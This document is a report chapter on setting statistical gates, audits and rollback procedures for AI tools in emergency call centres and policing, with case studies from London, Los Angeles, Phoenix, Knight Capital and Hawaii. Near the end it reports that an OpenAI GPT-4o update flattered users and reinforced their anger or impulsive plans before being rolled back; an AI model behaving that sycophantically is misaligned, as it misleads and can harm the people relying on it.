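A tool can meet all the numerical conditions before the next district is ready for it. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two AI tools in a large public school system that worked technically but stalled before wide use. One screens pupils' growth from photographs. Its team collected data and built an early model within two months, then needed over six more months to arrange access to additional schools. The paper distinguishes gaps that should block a rollout, such as doubt about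 whether sharing the data is legal, from gaps that should limit it to a pilot, such as too few trained operators. It offers no tested thresholds, so an agency has to set its own. For a call centre, an obvious test is whether the next district has enough staff to pick up handoffs.

### Faults that should stop a pilot at once

When Craighead County's assistant wrongly sent crash callers to an online form, one confirmed case was reason enough to act. The assistant would probably send the next crash caller there too, and waiting for a statistically convincing number of cases would only mean that more people were affected. A county in this position can send all crash calls to staff and keep using the assistant for questions about warrants while the programmer works on the fault.

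The repair also needs a test before crash calls return to the assistant. A dispatcher told reporters that words such as "emergency", "breathing" and "fire" make the assistant transfer a caller immediately, but a driver reporting a crash may use none of them. Testers should try "wreck", "fender bender" and "somebody hit me". Staff should also search the recordings since launch for other callers who got the wrong advice. Taylor's report does not give the number of these callers, which is needed to judge how widespread the fault was.

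Other events that justify immediate suspension include a call that disappears between the tool and the dispatcher's screen, a caller who asks for a person and cannot reach one, and a new software version that nobody at the agency approved. Even one such event is strong evidence of a fault that will recur.

A single missed emergency should not automatically end a pilot, because call-takers miss emergencies too. If the tool and staff both miss 1% of emergencies, the chance that the tool misses at least one in 300 is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. Stopping at the first miss would therefore end almost every pilot, including those where the tool performs as well as staff. Each miss should instead lead to an investigation the same day. If the investigation finds a cause that will recur, the supervisor suspends the tool. Otherwise, the miss goes into the count.

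### What a clean audit proves

An audit that finds no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If a tool fails on a share p of calls, the chance that n calls in a row all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

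With no misses in 3,000 audited calls, the bound is therefore about 1 miss per 1,000 calls. The bound on the share of emergencies missed is higher, because only some of the calls were emergencies. If 2% were, the audit contained 60 emergencies, and the bound is 3/60, or about 5%.

To bring the bound down to 1%, the county would need 300 emergencies without a miss, which means auditing 15,000 calls. If reviewers find one miss, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the county would need about 470 emergencies. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every miss they hear. If they recognise only half, all the bounds double.

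New Orleans has made the strongest public claim of this kind, that its crash-call tool processed every audited call properly. IBTimes UK pointed out that the 911 centre did not specify how it judged this. In Fox News's slightly clearer account, staff reviewed all the calls from the first three months and found no false positives or false negatives.

If those calls are the roughly 3,500 events that the supplier counted in 90 days, the bound is 3/3,500, or about 1 in 1,170, which is good evidence that the tool has no common fault. The danger, though, is to callers who are near a known crash but ringing about something else. If 1% of the callers were in that position, the audit included 35 of them, and the tool could still be mishandling up to about 8% of their calls. The centre has not published how many there were. Its own staff also reviewed the calls, so the claim would be more convincing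 if an outside reviewer listened to a sample.

The centre is preparing to use the same technology on 311, its non-emergency line. Callers there can ask about anything, so a clean record on one yes-or-no question is weak evidence that the technology will work on 311. The new task needs its own gate and its own count.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Audits put a limit on the tool's error rate. To find out whether the tool is worse than staff, the agency has to compare two rates, and this takes many more cases. The usual formula for the number in each group, or arm, is

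n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting differences in either direction. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the answer is 7.85 × 0.0295/0.0001, or about 2,300 cases per arm. At five emergencies a day, the tool would need 15 months to handle that many. A rise to 3% would show up in about 770 cases per arm, and a rise to 1.5% would take about 7,700.

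Limits for groups of callers have the same problem. For the most critical tools, CDDO's model allows an accuracy gap between groups of no more than three percentage points. Detecting a fall from 95% to 92% takes more than 1,000 cases in each group, and few agencies will receive 1,000 emergency calls from Vietnamese speakers during a pilot. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With ten groups and a 5% false-alarm rate in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This is why two misses in one group lead to a hold in the example gate, and why the tool does not expand to groups with too few cases.

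The figure of 2,300 also assumes that every case is independent, which fails if an agency gives the tool to whole districts. Calls from one district share the same staff, streets and hospitals, so their errors resemble one another. Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intra-cluster correlation, which is the share of the variation in errors that comes from differences between districts. The agency multiplies its sample size by

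1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of cases per district and ρ is the correlation. With 500 cases per district and a correlation of 0.01, the multiplier is 1 + 499 × 0.01, or about 6. The comparison then needs nearly 14,000 cases per arm, which means 28 districts with the tool and 28 without.

When the average error rate is 1%, even a correlation of 0.01 means that the districts' own rates typically differ from the average by about one percentage point, which is the size of the effect the agency is looking for. Longer trials hardly help, because at this correlation no district can supply more information than 100 independent cases, however many calls it takes, and 500 calls already supply the equivalent of 83. Randomising by call avoids most of the problem. Where the software can't do that, recruiting more districts is better than running a longer trial.

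Small agencies will not reach these numbers alone. Several centres using the same version of a tool could pool their cases, as long as they define a missed emergency the same way. Simulated callers can also test the assistant with 300 scripted emergencies in a few days. That is enough to catch a tool that fails to detect the word "overdose", though scripted calls are easier to understand than real ones.

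### Checking the results every week

An agency running an emergency line should not wait 15 months before looking at the errors. But checking repeatedly distorts an ordinary statistical test, because each check is another chance to be misled. If the tool is exactly as good as staff and the agency applies a test at the 5% significance level five times as cases accumulate, it has about a 14% chance of seeing a false difference at least once. With ten checks, the chance is about 19%. Checking repeatedly also lets someone who favors the tool wait for a good week and then call for expansion.

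A sequential rule solves this by setting limits that allow for repeated looks. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a simple one, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. The county compares two possibilities: the tool misses 1% of emergencies, or it misses 2%. The county keeps a running score that starts at 1 and shows how much better the second possibility explains the results than the first.

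1. Each missed emergency doubles the score, because a miss is twice as likely at 2% as at 1%.
2. Each emergency that the tool handles correctly multiplies the score by 0.98/0.99, a reduction of about 1%.
3. If the score reaches 4.75, the pilot stops.
4. If the score falls to 1/16, the tool has passed the safety condition for expansion.
5. Between these limits, the pilot holds at its present size.

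The limits come from the risks that the county will accept. Here it accepts a 5% chance of passing a tool that misses 2% and a 20% chance of stopping one that misses only 1%. The upper limit is 0.95/0.20 and the lower one is 0.05/0.80. The 80% power in the earlier formula implies the opposite priority, since it leaves a one-in-five chance of overlooking a doubling in missed emergencies. Staff do not have to calculate anything during a shift, because the rule fits in a table:

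| Emergencies so far | Misses that allow expansion | Misses that mean hold | Misses that mean stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None yet | 0–3 | 4 or more |
| 200 | None yet | 0–5 | 6 or more |
| 300 | 0 | 1–6 | 7 or more |
| 500 | 0–3 | 4–9 | 10 or more |
| 1,000 | 0–10 | 11–16 | 17 or more |

On average, the county would decide after roughly 400 emergencies if the tool misses 2% and 600 if it misses 1%. That is far fewer than 2,300 per arm, mainly because the rule treats the staff's rate of 1% as known and fixed. If winter brings harder calls, both the staff and the tool would miss more, and the rule might stop a good tool. The county should therefore keep measuring unaided work, as the Swedish trial of a risk score showed, and recalculate the limits if the staff's rate changes.

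The count of cases restarts with each new version of the software, since cases from the old version may not apply to the new one. Similarly, in CDDO's model, when a supplier changes the underlying AI model, a high-risk service pauses until someone has tested it again.

### What the 32% in Los Angeles measures

Even with accurate counts, an agency will get a misleading rate if it divides by the wrong total. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examined alerts from licence-plate readers in patrol cars during August and September 2025. The readers compare each plate with "hot lists" of stolen and wanted vehicles. Officers confirmed 161 alerts as correct matches, but the vehicles turned out not to be stolen. Another 337 alerts led officers to recover a stolen vehicle.

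Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* gives an error rate of 32.3% for cameras supplied by Flock Safety. The inspector general did not publish that figure. It is the 161 alerts in which officers recorded that the vehicle was not stolen, divided by 498, the total of those alerts and the 337 that officers recorded with one other outcome. The rate covers only alerts with one of these two recorded outcomes.

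The cameras had read the 161 plates correctly, so the figure does not measure their accuracy. The inspector general's explanation is that hot lists can be out of date, for instance when a plate stays listed after the owner gets the car back. The alerts also came from Axon's cameras, not Flock's. Los Angeles officers search Axon's plate data through Flock's software, which may explain why the two companies were confused.

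Dividing the 161 by other totals gives very different rates. The alerts involved 5,911 different plates, and 161 is 2.7% of those. The department's cameras of all kinds made 210.6 million plate reads in the two months, so 161 is about one in every 1.3 million reads. A critic could quote the 32% and a supplier the one in 1.3 million, but neither figure measures how likely an alert is to be wrong. For 4,575 alerts, officers chose "no action taken" or left the field blank, which the software records in the same way. Nobody knows how many of those vehicles were stolen. The inspector general warns that the data are neither complete nor accurate, and the published categories add up to more than 5,911.

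The data also do not show how many innocent drivers the police stopped. 404 Media concluded that false stops seem to be very common, but the inspector general did not count how many of the 161 alerts led to one, and under department policy officers are supposed to try to verify an alert before stopping a car. A mistaken stop can be dangerous. In 46 of the 68 stops that ended in an arrest, officers used high-risk tactics, which generally means drawing their guns and ordering people out of the car.

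To decide whether to expand its use of plate readers, an agency needs a record of each alert showing whether officers stopped the vehicle and whether the listing was still valid. The inspector general recommended standard documentation of these stops and a suspension of new cameras until the public had been heard. Two months later, the police commissioners approved the three-month streetlight pilot. Unless the department has changed its record-keeping since then, the pilot's figures will have the same gaps.

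### Phoenix and the evidence on AI-drafted reports

Phoenix's police are testing Axon's report-drafting software, Draft One, from 1 October to 31 December 2026. According to ABC15 (2026), two investigative units and the patrol officers in one precinct are taking part. For patrol, the department will track overtime, response times, calls answered, arrests, how often officers switch on their cameras, and time spent writing. For investigators, it will track overtime, writing time and case outcomes. It will then decide whether to extend the test or move towards using the tool across the department.

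These measures suit the pilot's purpose, which is to free officers for patrol, but none of them directly measures whether the reports are accurate. An officer who takes only two minutes to sign a draft containing a false detail improves the writing-time figure. Case outcomes might eventually show some of the damage, but many cases from a 90-day pilot will not have reached court by the end of December.

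The pilot includes a check on officers' attention. Councilwoman Ann O'Brien told ABC15 that the software plants an error in every draft, which the officer must find before signing. The department could record how often officers find it at the first attempt. That rate would be an imperfect guide, because an officer who knows there is one planted error may stop reading carefully after finding it, and real errors may be harder to spot.

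It is practical to test directly whether reports that began as AI drafts contain more errors. Reviewers would compare a random sample of reports with the recordings, without knowing which began as AI drafts, and count false or missing details. If 10% of ordinary reports contain a serious error, detecting a rise to 20% would take about 200 reports of each kind. Reviewing all 400 at half an hour each would take 200 hours. Detecting a rise to 15% would take about 680 reports of each kind.

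Even the time saving is uncertain. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in a medium-sized American department. Across 755 reports, AI assistance made no significant difference to writing time, after allowing for similarities between reports by the same officer. A further analysis of 6,084 reports over a full year gave the same result. In 2025 Anchorage's police decided not to keep Draft One after a three-month trial, because it had not saved officers the time they had hoped for. Suppliers have updated their language models since the 2024 trial, so Phoenix may get a different result, but it can't assume a saving. Accuracy, which Phoenix has not measured, matters more than time because Adams found that AI-drafted reports are less accurate.

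If the pilot shows a large saving of time and nobody has checked accuracy, the sensible decision in January is to hold.

### London's ambulance dispatch system in 1992

On 26 October 1992 the London Ambulance Service switched its whole control room to a new computer system, and within hours it was losing track of its ambulances. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) is the fullest record of what happened. The system was conventional software, but like today's AI dispatch tools, it recommended a vehicle for each call.

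The service had planned to introduce everything at once on 8 January 1992. When it missed that date, it brought in the system piecemeal in three phases:

1. Call-takers typed in the details and the computer helped to locate the address. Printers passed the details to human allocators, who chose an ambulance using their usual paper records.
2. Allocators received calls on screen, and the system tracked vehicles and sent messages to crews. The allocators still chose the ambulance and kept their paper records.
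3. Call-takers accepted the computer's choice if the ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes. Allocators dealt with the rest, and there was no paper.

The first two phases ran division by division and exposed many faults. Because of a mistake in a formula, the system could not identify every 53rd vehicle, and nobody corrected this until October. Radio channels became overloaded when crews changed shifts, and the software sometimes failed to find the nearest ambulance. A staged rollout is meant to expose such faults, but the service had not set any condition for moving to the next phase.

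In March 1992 the service's systems manager reviewed the project. He found that the software linking the computer to the radios was failing almost daily and that nobody had tested the communications at full volume. He recommended that all parties sign a written rollout plan before work went further. The board had asked for this review but never received it. The chief executive drew on it for his own report to the regional health authority, in which he wrote that there was no evidence that the full software would prove unreliable. The inquiry team commented that in a system of this kind "negative assurance is not enough". Finding no faults is reassuring only in proportion to how hard someone has looked for them, which the rule of three expresses in numbers.

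The service even had the information it needed to set a gate for going live. Staff had submitted 1,513 fault reports and graded each by severity, and 81 were still open on 26 October. Two of these were in the second most serious category, for faults that would stop the system from working in live operation until they were fixed. Another 44 were in the category for faults that would give patients a poorer service. A simple rule against going live with any open fault in the top two categories would have stopped the launch.

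The final phase also changed much more than the scale of the rollout. On the same morning, the service removed the paper records, rearranged the control room, merged three divisions into one London-wide operation and let the computer's choices stand. Until then, allocators had been correcting the system's mistakes from their own records. The software worked the same way before and after the change, so the earlier phases had tested the software together with the people who corrected its errors.

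Without those corrections, mistakes led to more mistakes. The system had wrong positions for some vehicles, so it sent two ambulances to one patient or passed over the nearest one. Each mismatch produced a warning message, and the growing queue of messages slowed the computer. Patients who were still waiting rang again, and at the worst point callers waited an average of about ten minutes for an answer. The service carried fewer emergency patients than on an average October day.

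On the afternoon of 27 October, staff went back to the semi-manual method. On 4 November that method failed too, because a programmer had left in code that used up a little memory each time an ambulance was sent out. The backup computer did not take over, and nobody had tested whether it would. The press linked several deaths to the delays, but by the time of the inquiry no coroner's court had concluded that a late ambulance had caused a death.

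The inquiry team thought the next phase should never begin until there was "total confidence" in the current one. The principle is right, but "total confidence" is a poor test for moving on, because taken literally it would block every system, and in practice the most optimistic manager could declare confidence. The chief executive's report of April 1992 had already said that nothing further should happen until the project team had fully tested and approved the system. London lacked a number that the system had to reach and a person outside the project to check that it had.

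### How deadlines and past spending override a gate

The deadline had shaped the London project long before the launch. Consultants had advised allowing 19 months to adapt an existing product and significantly longer to build a new one. The service wanted new software less than a year after advertising the contract. Most of the interested suppliers raised concerns, but managers told them the timetable was not negotiable. The service shortlisted only bids that promised to meet the deadline, so it had to choose among companies that were either unusually capable or too optimistic. It chose the cheapest bid, from a consortium whose software company had never built a comparable system.

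A deadline also changes how people treat bad news. In November 1991 an internal reviewer found many problems but recommended keeping the January date to maintain pressure on the suppliers. Managers and staff told the inquiry team that nobody felt able to challenge deadlines set from the top. South West Thames Regional Health Authority, members of parliament and the press had all pressed the service for faster response times, and the inquiry team doubted they would have allowed a slower rollout. A gate would have needed support from outside the service as well as inside it.

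Past spending probably added to the pressure. In 1990 the service had abandoned an earlier dispatch system, which had received about £7.5 million in funding, because it failed a load test. The test worked as a gate should, but the abandoned system was very expensive, and managers who had recently written off one system had strong reasons not to write off a second.

Money already spent should not affect the decision, because the agency cannot get it back. Suppose a county has spent $900,000 on a tool, would need $200,000 more to extend it, and now expects $150,000 of benefit from the extension. The county will be down $900,000 if it stops and $950,000 if it continues. The $900,000 is lost in both cases, yet in meetings people usually cite it as a reason to continue, because stopping means somebody has to admit the loss.

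Deadlines are most harmful when a pilot is too short to give a clear result. In 90 days, the county with five emergencies a day collects 450 cases. If the tool misses six of them, the sequential rule requires the agency to hold. But if the contract discount expires on day 91 and the mayor has announced a date, the agency will be under pressure to expand, and people can easily mistake six misses in 450 for success. The agency should therefore set the pilot's length by dividing the number of cases it needs by the number it expects each day.

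The agency can set a date for the decision meeting without setting one for expansion. The contract should let the agency hold at the pilot price for at least as long as the pilot lasted, so that it doesn't lose the discount by waiting for more cases. Reviewers should send their findings directly to the people who vote, without a manager summarising them first. The board can still decide to expand if the tool fails a condition, since conditions written months earlier are sometimes wrong. It should then publish the failed condition and its reasons for going ahead. If the board lowers a threshold after seeing the results, the count should start again.

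## Switching the tool off and restoring the earlier system

When a pilot fails a gate or a supervisor suspends a tool, staff have to stop using the tool on live calls and replace it with a working alternative. How much they remove depends on what they know about the fault. The table gives four levels of rollback, from least to most complete. The times are targets for a centre to rehearse, not measured averages.

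| Level | Trigger | Who acts | Time | What must already exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the output | Wrong or excessive prompts, cause unknown | Shift supervisor | Under a minute | A switch that blanks the prompts while the tool keeps logging; staff who can work without them |
| Narrow the limits | A fault confined to one call type, language or area | Shift supervisor | A few minutes | Separate settings for each call type; enough people to take those calls |
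| Return to the previous version | A fault that arrived with an update | Pilot's manager, with the technical lead or supplier | Ten minutes to a day | The old version with its settings, and a recent test that it still runs |
| Remove the tool | A fault in every version, or a supplier the agency no longer trusts | Supervisor diverts the calls; the body that approved the pilot ends it | Minutes to divert, weeks to remove equipment | Another route for calls; a contract that lets the agency leave |

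Hiding the output suits triage prompts and risk scores. The tool keeps running, as it did in the shadow trial, so engineers can see whether the fault continues. An automated call answerer speaks directly to callers, so the supervisor has to divert its calls to people instead.

Returning to the previous version helps only if that version was sound. If call-takers notice on Thursday that the tool mishandles reports of a gas smell, Tuesday's update may have introduced the fault, or it may have been there since launch. A supervisor who can't tell should divert the calls first and let the technical lead determine later which version, if any, is safe to restore.

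### The procedure in order

1. **Detect.** Someone notices a pattern in complaints, repeat calls, audits or error messages. Each of these needs a named person who reads it during the shift.
2. **Decide.** The supervisor chooses a level and notes the time. She doesn't need to know the cause.
3. **Switch.** Staff hide, narrow, restore or divert. If the tool takes 40 calls an hour and each lasts three minutes, two callers will be talking to it at any moment, and the switch should pass them to a person instead of cutting them off.
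4. **Confirm that the old path works.** Someone rings the line from an outside phone, reports the problem that exposed the fault, and checks that the call reaches a person and creates a correct record in CAD.
5. **Correct actions already taken.** Staff find the people whom the tool misdirected, call them back, and recall or redirect any crews it sent to the wrong place.
6. **Record.** The log shows when the fault began, when staff noticed it, and when they decided, switched, confirmed and made the last callback. It also lists callers they could not reach.

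Suppose the tool handles 40 calls an hour and misdirects 5% of them, or two an hour. Staff take 6 hours to detect the fault, 2 hours to decide to switch the tool off and 10 minutes to restore the earlier system. In those 8 hours and 10 minutes, the tool misdirects about 16 calls.

| Change | Duration of the fault | Callers misdirected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 h 10 min | 16.3 |
| Switch in 1 minute instead of 10 | 8 h 1 min | 16.0 |
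| Decide in 15 minutes instead of 2 hours | 6 h 25 min | 12.8 |
| Detect in 2 hours instead of 6 | 4 h 10 min | 8.3 |
| Detect in 2 hours and decide in 15 minutes | 2 h 25 min | 4.8 |

Closer checking and allowing a supervisor to act alone would together spare more than 11 callers, compared with a third of a caller for the one-click rollback that a supplier might advertise.

The 16 callers are also hard to find. The tool took about 327 calls while the fault lasted, and its log doesn't show which ones it got wrong, because it didn't detect the errors. At three minutes a recording, listening to all 327 takes about 16 hours of staff time, or four hours for four people. Staff should start with the calls that the tool closed without a handoff, since nobody at the centre has spoken to those callers. If the fault has a recognisable pattern, searching the transcripts for words such as "gas" and "smell"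 may find the most urgent calls within minutes.

An error rate of 5% would mean about 16 bad calls in 327, but the true number could easily be anywhere from 9 to 24, so reviewers shouldn't stop at the sixteenth. They also need to search from when the fault began, often the installation of a new version, rather than from the first complaint. If they recognise nine in ten of the bad calls, one or two callers will still be waiting for help that isn't coming. A text message asking everyone the tool dealt with to ring again if they still need help would reach some of them.

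### Knight Capital: when removing the new code spread the fault

Restoring old software can be dangerous if something else has changed in the meantime. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after an error in the system that sent its orders to the market. The regulator's findings are in the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). (The SEC is the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.)

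The system contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. A flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, used to switch it on. A change in 2005 had disconnected the counter that stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order. In 2012, Knight's engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg for a new stock exchange programme, and they reused the old flag to activate the new code.

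Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. The stages probably couldn't have revealed the mistake, because the exchange programme did not start until 1 August and there was no reason for orders with the flag set to reach the servers before then.

When trading opened, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders without counting what it had already bought or sold. Staff looked for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they uninstalled the new code from the seven working servers, and incoming flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

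The old code had been harmless only as long as nobody sent it flagged orders. A dispatch centre could make the same mistake with its incident codes. Suppose code 7 in a county's CAD used to mean a test call, and an update changes it to mean a gas leak. If staff restore the old answering software but leave the new codes in CAD, the software will discard reports of gas leaks as test calls. Staff have to restore the old codes along with the software, and somebody should test the system with a simulated gas leak report before it handles real calls.

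Disconnecting the system from the market would have stopped the losses whatever the cause, but the SEC found that technology staff had no clear guidance on when to do so. Staff had also received a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails naming the disabled function to a group of employees, who did not generally read such messages.

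A broker that disconnects from the market loses some business, but an emergency centre still has to answer its callers. So Knight's case is a good argument for stopping a tool first and repairing it afterwards, but only where staff can take over the calls.

### London's failed changeover in 2011

London's ambulance service spent most of a day without a working computer dispatch system after its first attempt to introduce the CommandPoint software failed, even though it had an earlier system to go back to. CommandPoint, from the American company Northrop Grumman, was to replace CTAK, which the service's own staff had developed. According to minutes in London Ambulance Service's *Trust Board* (2011), the control room switched to CommandPoint at 5:00 on 8 June 2011. At 10:07 technical problems forced it to switch to paper, and managers decided to keep using paper until the evening. Staff then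 restored CTAK, and normal operation resumed in the early hours of 9 June.

The servers had run out of processing capacity, although the service was not particularly busy that morning. Some workstations kept losing their connection, others flickered, and the automatic assignment of vehicles was faulty. Earlier tests had not reproduced the conditions of a live control room.

The later investigation, summarised in London Ambulance Service's *Trust Board* (2012), found that some patients had waited more than three hours longer than they should have. A doctor audited a sample of the calls handled on paper and identified 10 in which the delay might have affected the outcome. One patient died of a cardiac arrest. According to Digital Health's *LAS plans for IT go-live and failure* (2012), the investigators thought a faster response was unlikely to have saved this patient, while a separate inquiry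 could not determine whether it would have.

The investigators concluded that managers could have returned to CTAK sooner if they had known all the facts and had recognised the risk of working on paper for so long. The service's own technical staff could not see the load on the new servers. Nobody had decided in advance what server load or drop in performance would justify returning to the old system, and there was no procedure for a critical failure. The investigators did not estimate how many hours a better decision would have saved, so the harm from the delay is unknown.

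The harm was also hard to measure because the paper call forms lacked the incident number that would have linked them to the ambulance crews' patient records. Printing a space for that number on the form would have made every affected patient easier to trace.

### Practising the way back

After the failure, the London project adopted what its managers called "flip flop" testing, in which the control room switches to the new system for a while and then switches back. The plan for early 2012 had four live runs, each longer than the last:

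| Date | Plan |
|---|---|
| 21–22 February | First live run, for a limited period |
| 6–7 March | Second live run |
| 13–14 or 16–17 March | Third live run |
| 27–28 March | Fourth live run, with the intention of staying on the new system |

The board had added a run in December because the earlier schedule left no room for a strike or for pressure on response times. It met after the first run to hear the results before approving more. Managers considered moving the third run from a Wednesday to a Friday so the system would face a busy period.

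Before the final changeover, staff tested CommandPoint in three runs and practised the planned return to CTAK after each one. A centre introducing an AI call answerer could do the same by ending each of the first few days of use with a planned return to human call-takers, during working hours and with extra staff present.

CTAK was 15 years old and the service had described it as unstable, so technical staff checked whether it could carry the service through the 2012 Olympics if CommandPoint failed again. Consultants expected the Games to raise activity by 5.6% to 8.9%, and the hardware had already coped with rises of about 15% on New Year's Eve. The staff proposed extra monitoring and a freeze on changes. They also noticed that the server warranty would expire on 30 March, two days after the final changeover, and would need extending. An agency that keeps an old phone menu as a fallback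 should also check for expiring licences and support contracts.

On 27 March the board approved the final run, provided the chief operating officer was satisfied that staff had resolved, worked around or downgraded the five issues left from the third run and that no others had come to light. The minutes in London Ambulance Service (2012) record that the service could still return to CTAK if necessary. CommandPoint went live at 3:00 on 28 March, according to Digital Health's *LAS gets CommandPoint live* (2012). The Register's *London ambulances on second try with CommandPoint 999 software* (2012) reported that the service had already decommissioned CTAK, which is hard to reconcile with the board's minutes of 27 March.

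This time the service stayed on the new system, though callers waited longer in March. The slowest 5% waited at least 29 seconds for an answer, compared with 9 seconds over the whole year. London Ambulance Service noted that March was the month of the changeover, but demand was also high, so the new system may not explain all of the difference. It is also unclear how much the live runs contributed to the success, because Northrop Grumman had corrected faults and staff had received more training. The service still needed a fallback after the changeover, since it lost its dispatch system on New Year's Day 2017, as London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) describes.

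### What software can reverse by itself

*Statement 36* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI advises agencies to write a rollback strategy that protects their data, and to run health checks before sending traffic to a new version. If a critical failure that the agency defined in advance occurs, the system should automatically return to the last stable version. For any other failure, a person should analyse the problem and decide what to do. The statement uses the word "should", so its advice is not binding.

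On an emergency line, automatic rollback suits faults that software can detect, such as a tool that doesn't respond within ten seconds or loses its connection to CAD. It would not have helped the 16 callers in the example, because the software detected no fault in their calls. A version that never crashes may still send people to the wrong place, so the agency should define the last stable version as the last one that passed a gate.

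The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, says that organisations should have mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance or results don't match its intended use. It also says that people should know who is responsible for using these mechanisms. The framework sets no time limits, so a centre could claim to meet this provision with a switch that takes two days to authorise. Centres therefore need to set and test their own time limits.

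There is little evidence on how often AI rollbacks succeed. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system for upgrading the skills of a simulated robot. When a new version's behaviour drifted after activation, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of cases. This figure comes from a prototype in simulation and cannot be applied directly to a call centre. But Qin and colleagues give a reason to expect difficulty elsewhere, because they note that common methods of releasing and reversing software were designed for web services that treat each request separately. Dispatch software has effects that last beyond each request, so restoring an earlier version leaves ambulances wherever the faulty version sent them.

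### Correcting an alert that people have already acted on

Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones and broadcasters across the state at 8:07 on 13 January 2018. A warning officer had mistaken a drill for a real attack. Officials knew within about three minutes that there was no missile. At 8:12 they cancelled the alert, which stopped the system from resending it but did not notify people who had already received it. The agency posted a denial on social media at about 8:20. The correction reached phones at 8:45, 38 minutes after the warning. The Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, investigated the incident and published its report that April.

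The agency had not foreseen that it might send a false alert, so it had no procedure or message ready for correcting one. Staff had to work out which type of alert they could use for a correction, check their choice with the federal emergency agency and write the text. Detecting the error quickly did little good, because the alert had reached everybody at once and there was nothing left to switch off. Almost all of the delay came in the fifth step of the procedure.

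A call centre can prepare its corrections in advance, as Hawaii could have, although Hawaii's error did not involve AI and a call centre rarely misleads a whole state. Before launch, the centre can write the callback script and text message, translate them into the languages its callers speak, and decide who may send them. The message might read: "Our automated service may have given you wrong advice today. If you still need help, call 911." Staff should also send the message to a few of their own phones to check whether the phone company blocks it as spam.

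On the evening of 20 October 2025, an AI system that searches camera footage for guns at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a 16-year-old student who had been holding a crisp packet. The school system's security staff reviewed the images, saw no weapon and quickly cancelled the alert. The principal did not know about the cancellation and reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the student, then searched him and found nothing.

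The human reviewers reached the right answer, but by then the alert had started a second chain of messages, from the principal to the school officer and then to the precinct, and no one passed the cancellation along that chain. Anyone who withdraws an alert therefore has to contact each person who received it, ask whom they told, and get an acknowledgement. If police are on their way, the dispatcher should tell them by radio and have them repeat the message back.

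A better cancellation might not have arrived in time. The police were also responding to a report from people at the school, so they might have gone to check even if they had heard that reviewers had dismissed the alert, but they would have had a reason to approach differently. One case can't show how often cancellations fail. To find out, a school system would have to log every cancelled alert and what each recipient did next.

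### Models that the supplier controls

A county that runs ordinary software on its own servers can keep last month's version and reinstall it. Many AI tools instead send each call over the internet to a model on the supplier's computers, so the county has no copy. The supplier can change the model without telling anyone or retire the version that worked. The supplier may also rent the model from a larger company, as Penda's clinics in Kenya did when they built their tool on an OpenAI model. The county then depends on a contract between the two companies that it has never seen.

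OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, shows how long a rollback can take even when one company controls the whole system. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was too flattering and agreeable, and could reinforce users' doubts, anger or impulsive plans. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

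By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong. That night it tried to reduce the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

A county would have had to wait for the supplier through all of this. If the switch in the earlier example takes 24 hours instead of 10 minutes, the fault lasts 32 hours and the tool misdirects 64 callers. The speed of the switch then matters a great deal, unless the centre can divert calls to people while the supplier restores the model. A centre should therefore always control the diversion through its own phone system, so that it works even if the supplier doesn't respond.

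The comparison with a dispatch tool is limited because flattery in a chatbot is a different fault from sending a caller to the wrong place, and because ChatGPT is a consumer product whose model OpenAI updates regularly. Businesses that rent OpenAI's models can usually choose a dated version that stays the same until OpenAI retires it. A county should find out which arrangement its supplier uses. Retirement can also be abrupt. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5. It restored GPT-4o for paying users within days after complaints, but customers cannot count on enough people complaining to reverse a retirement.

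To restore the earlier version of a tool, engineers have to bring back the old model along with the prompts, thresholds and data formats used with it. Suppose the old model gave each call an urgency score and the tool alerted a supervisor at 0.7 or above. The new model gives lower scores to the same calls, so engineers reduce the threshold to 0.5. If they later restore the old model but leave the threshold at 0.5, supervisors will receive far too many alerts and may start to ignore them. If an update had instead raised the threshold and nobody lowered it again, the tool would miss emergencies that it used to catch.

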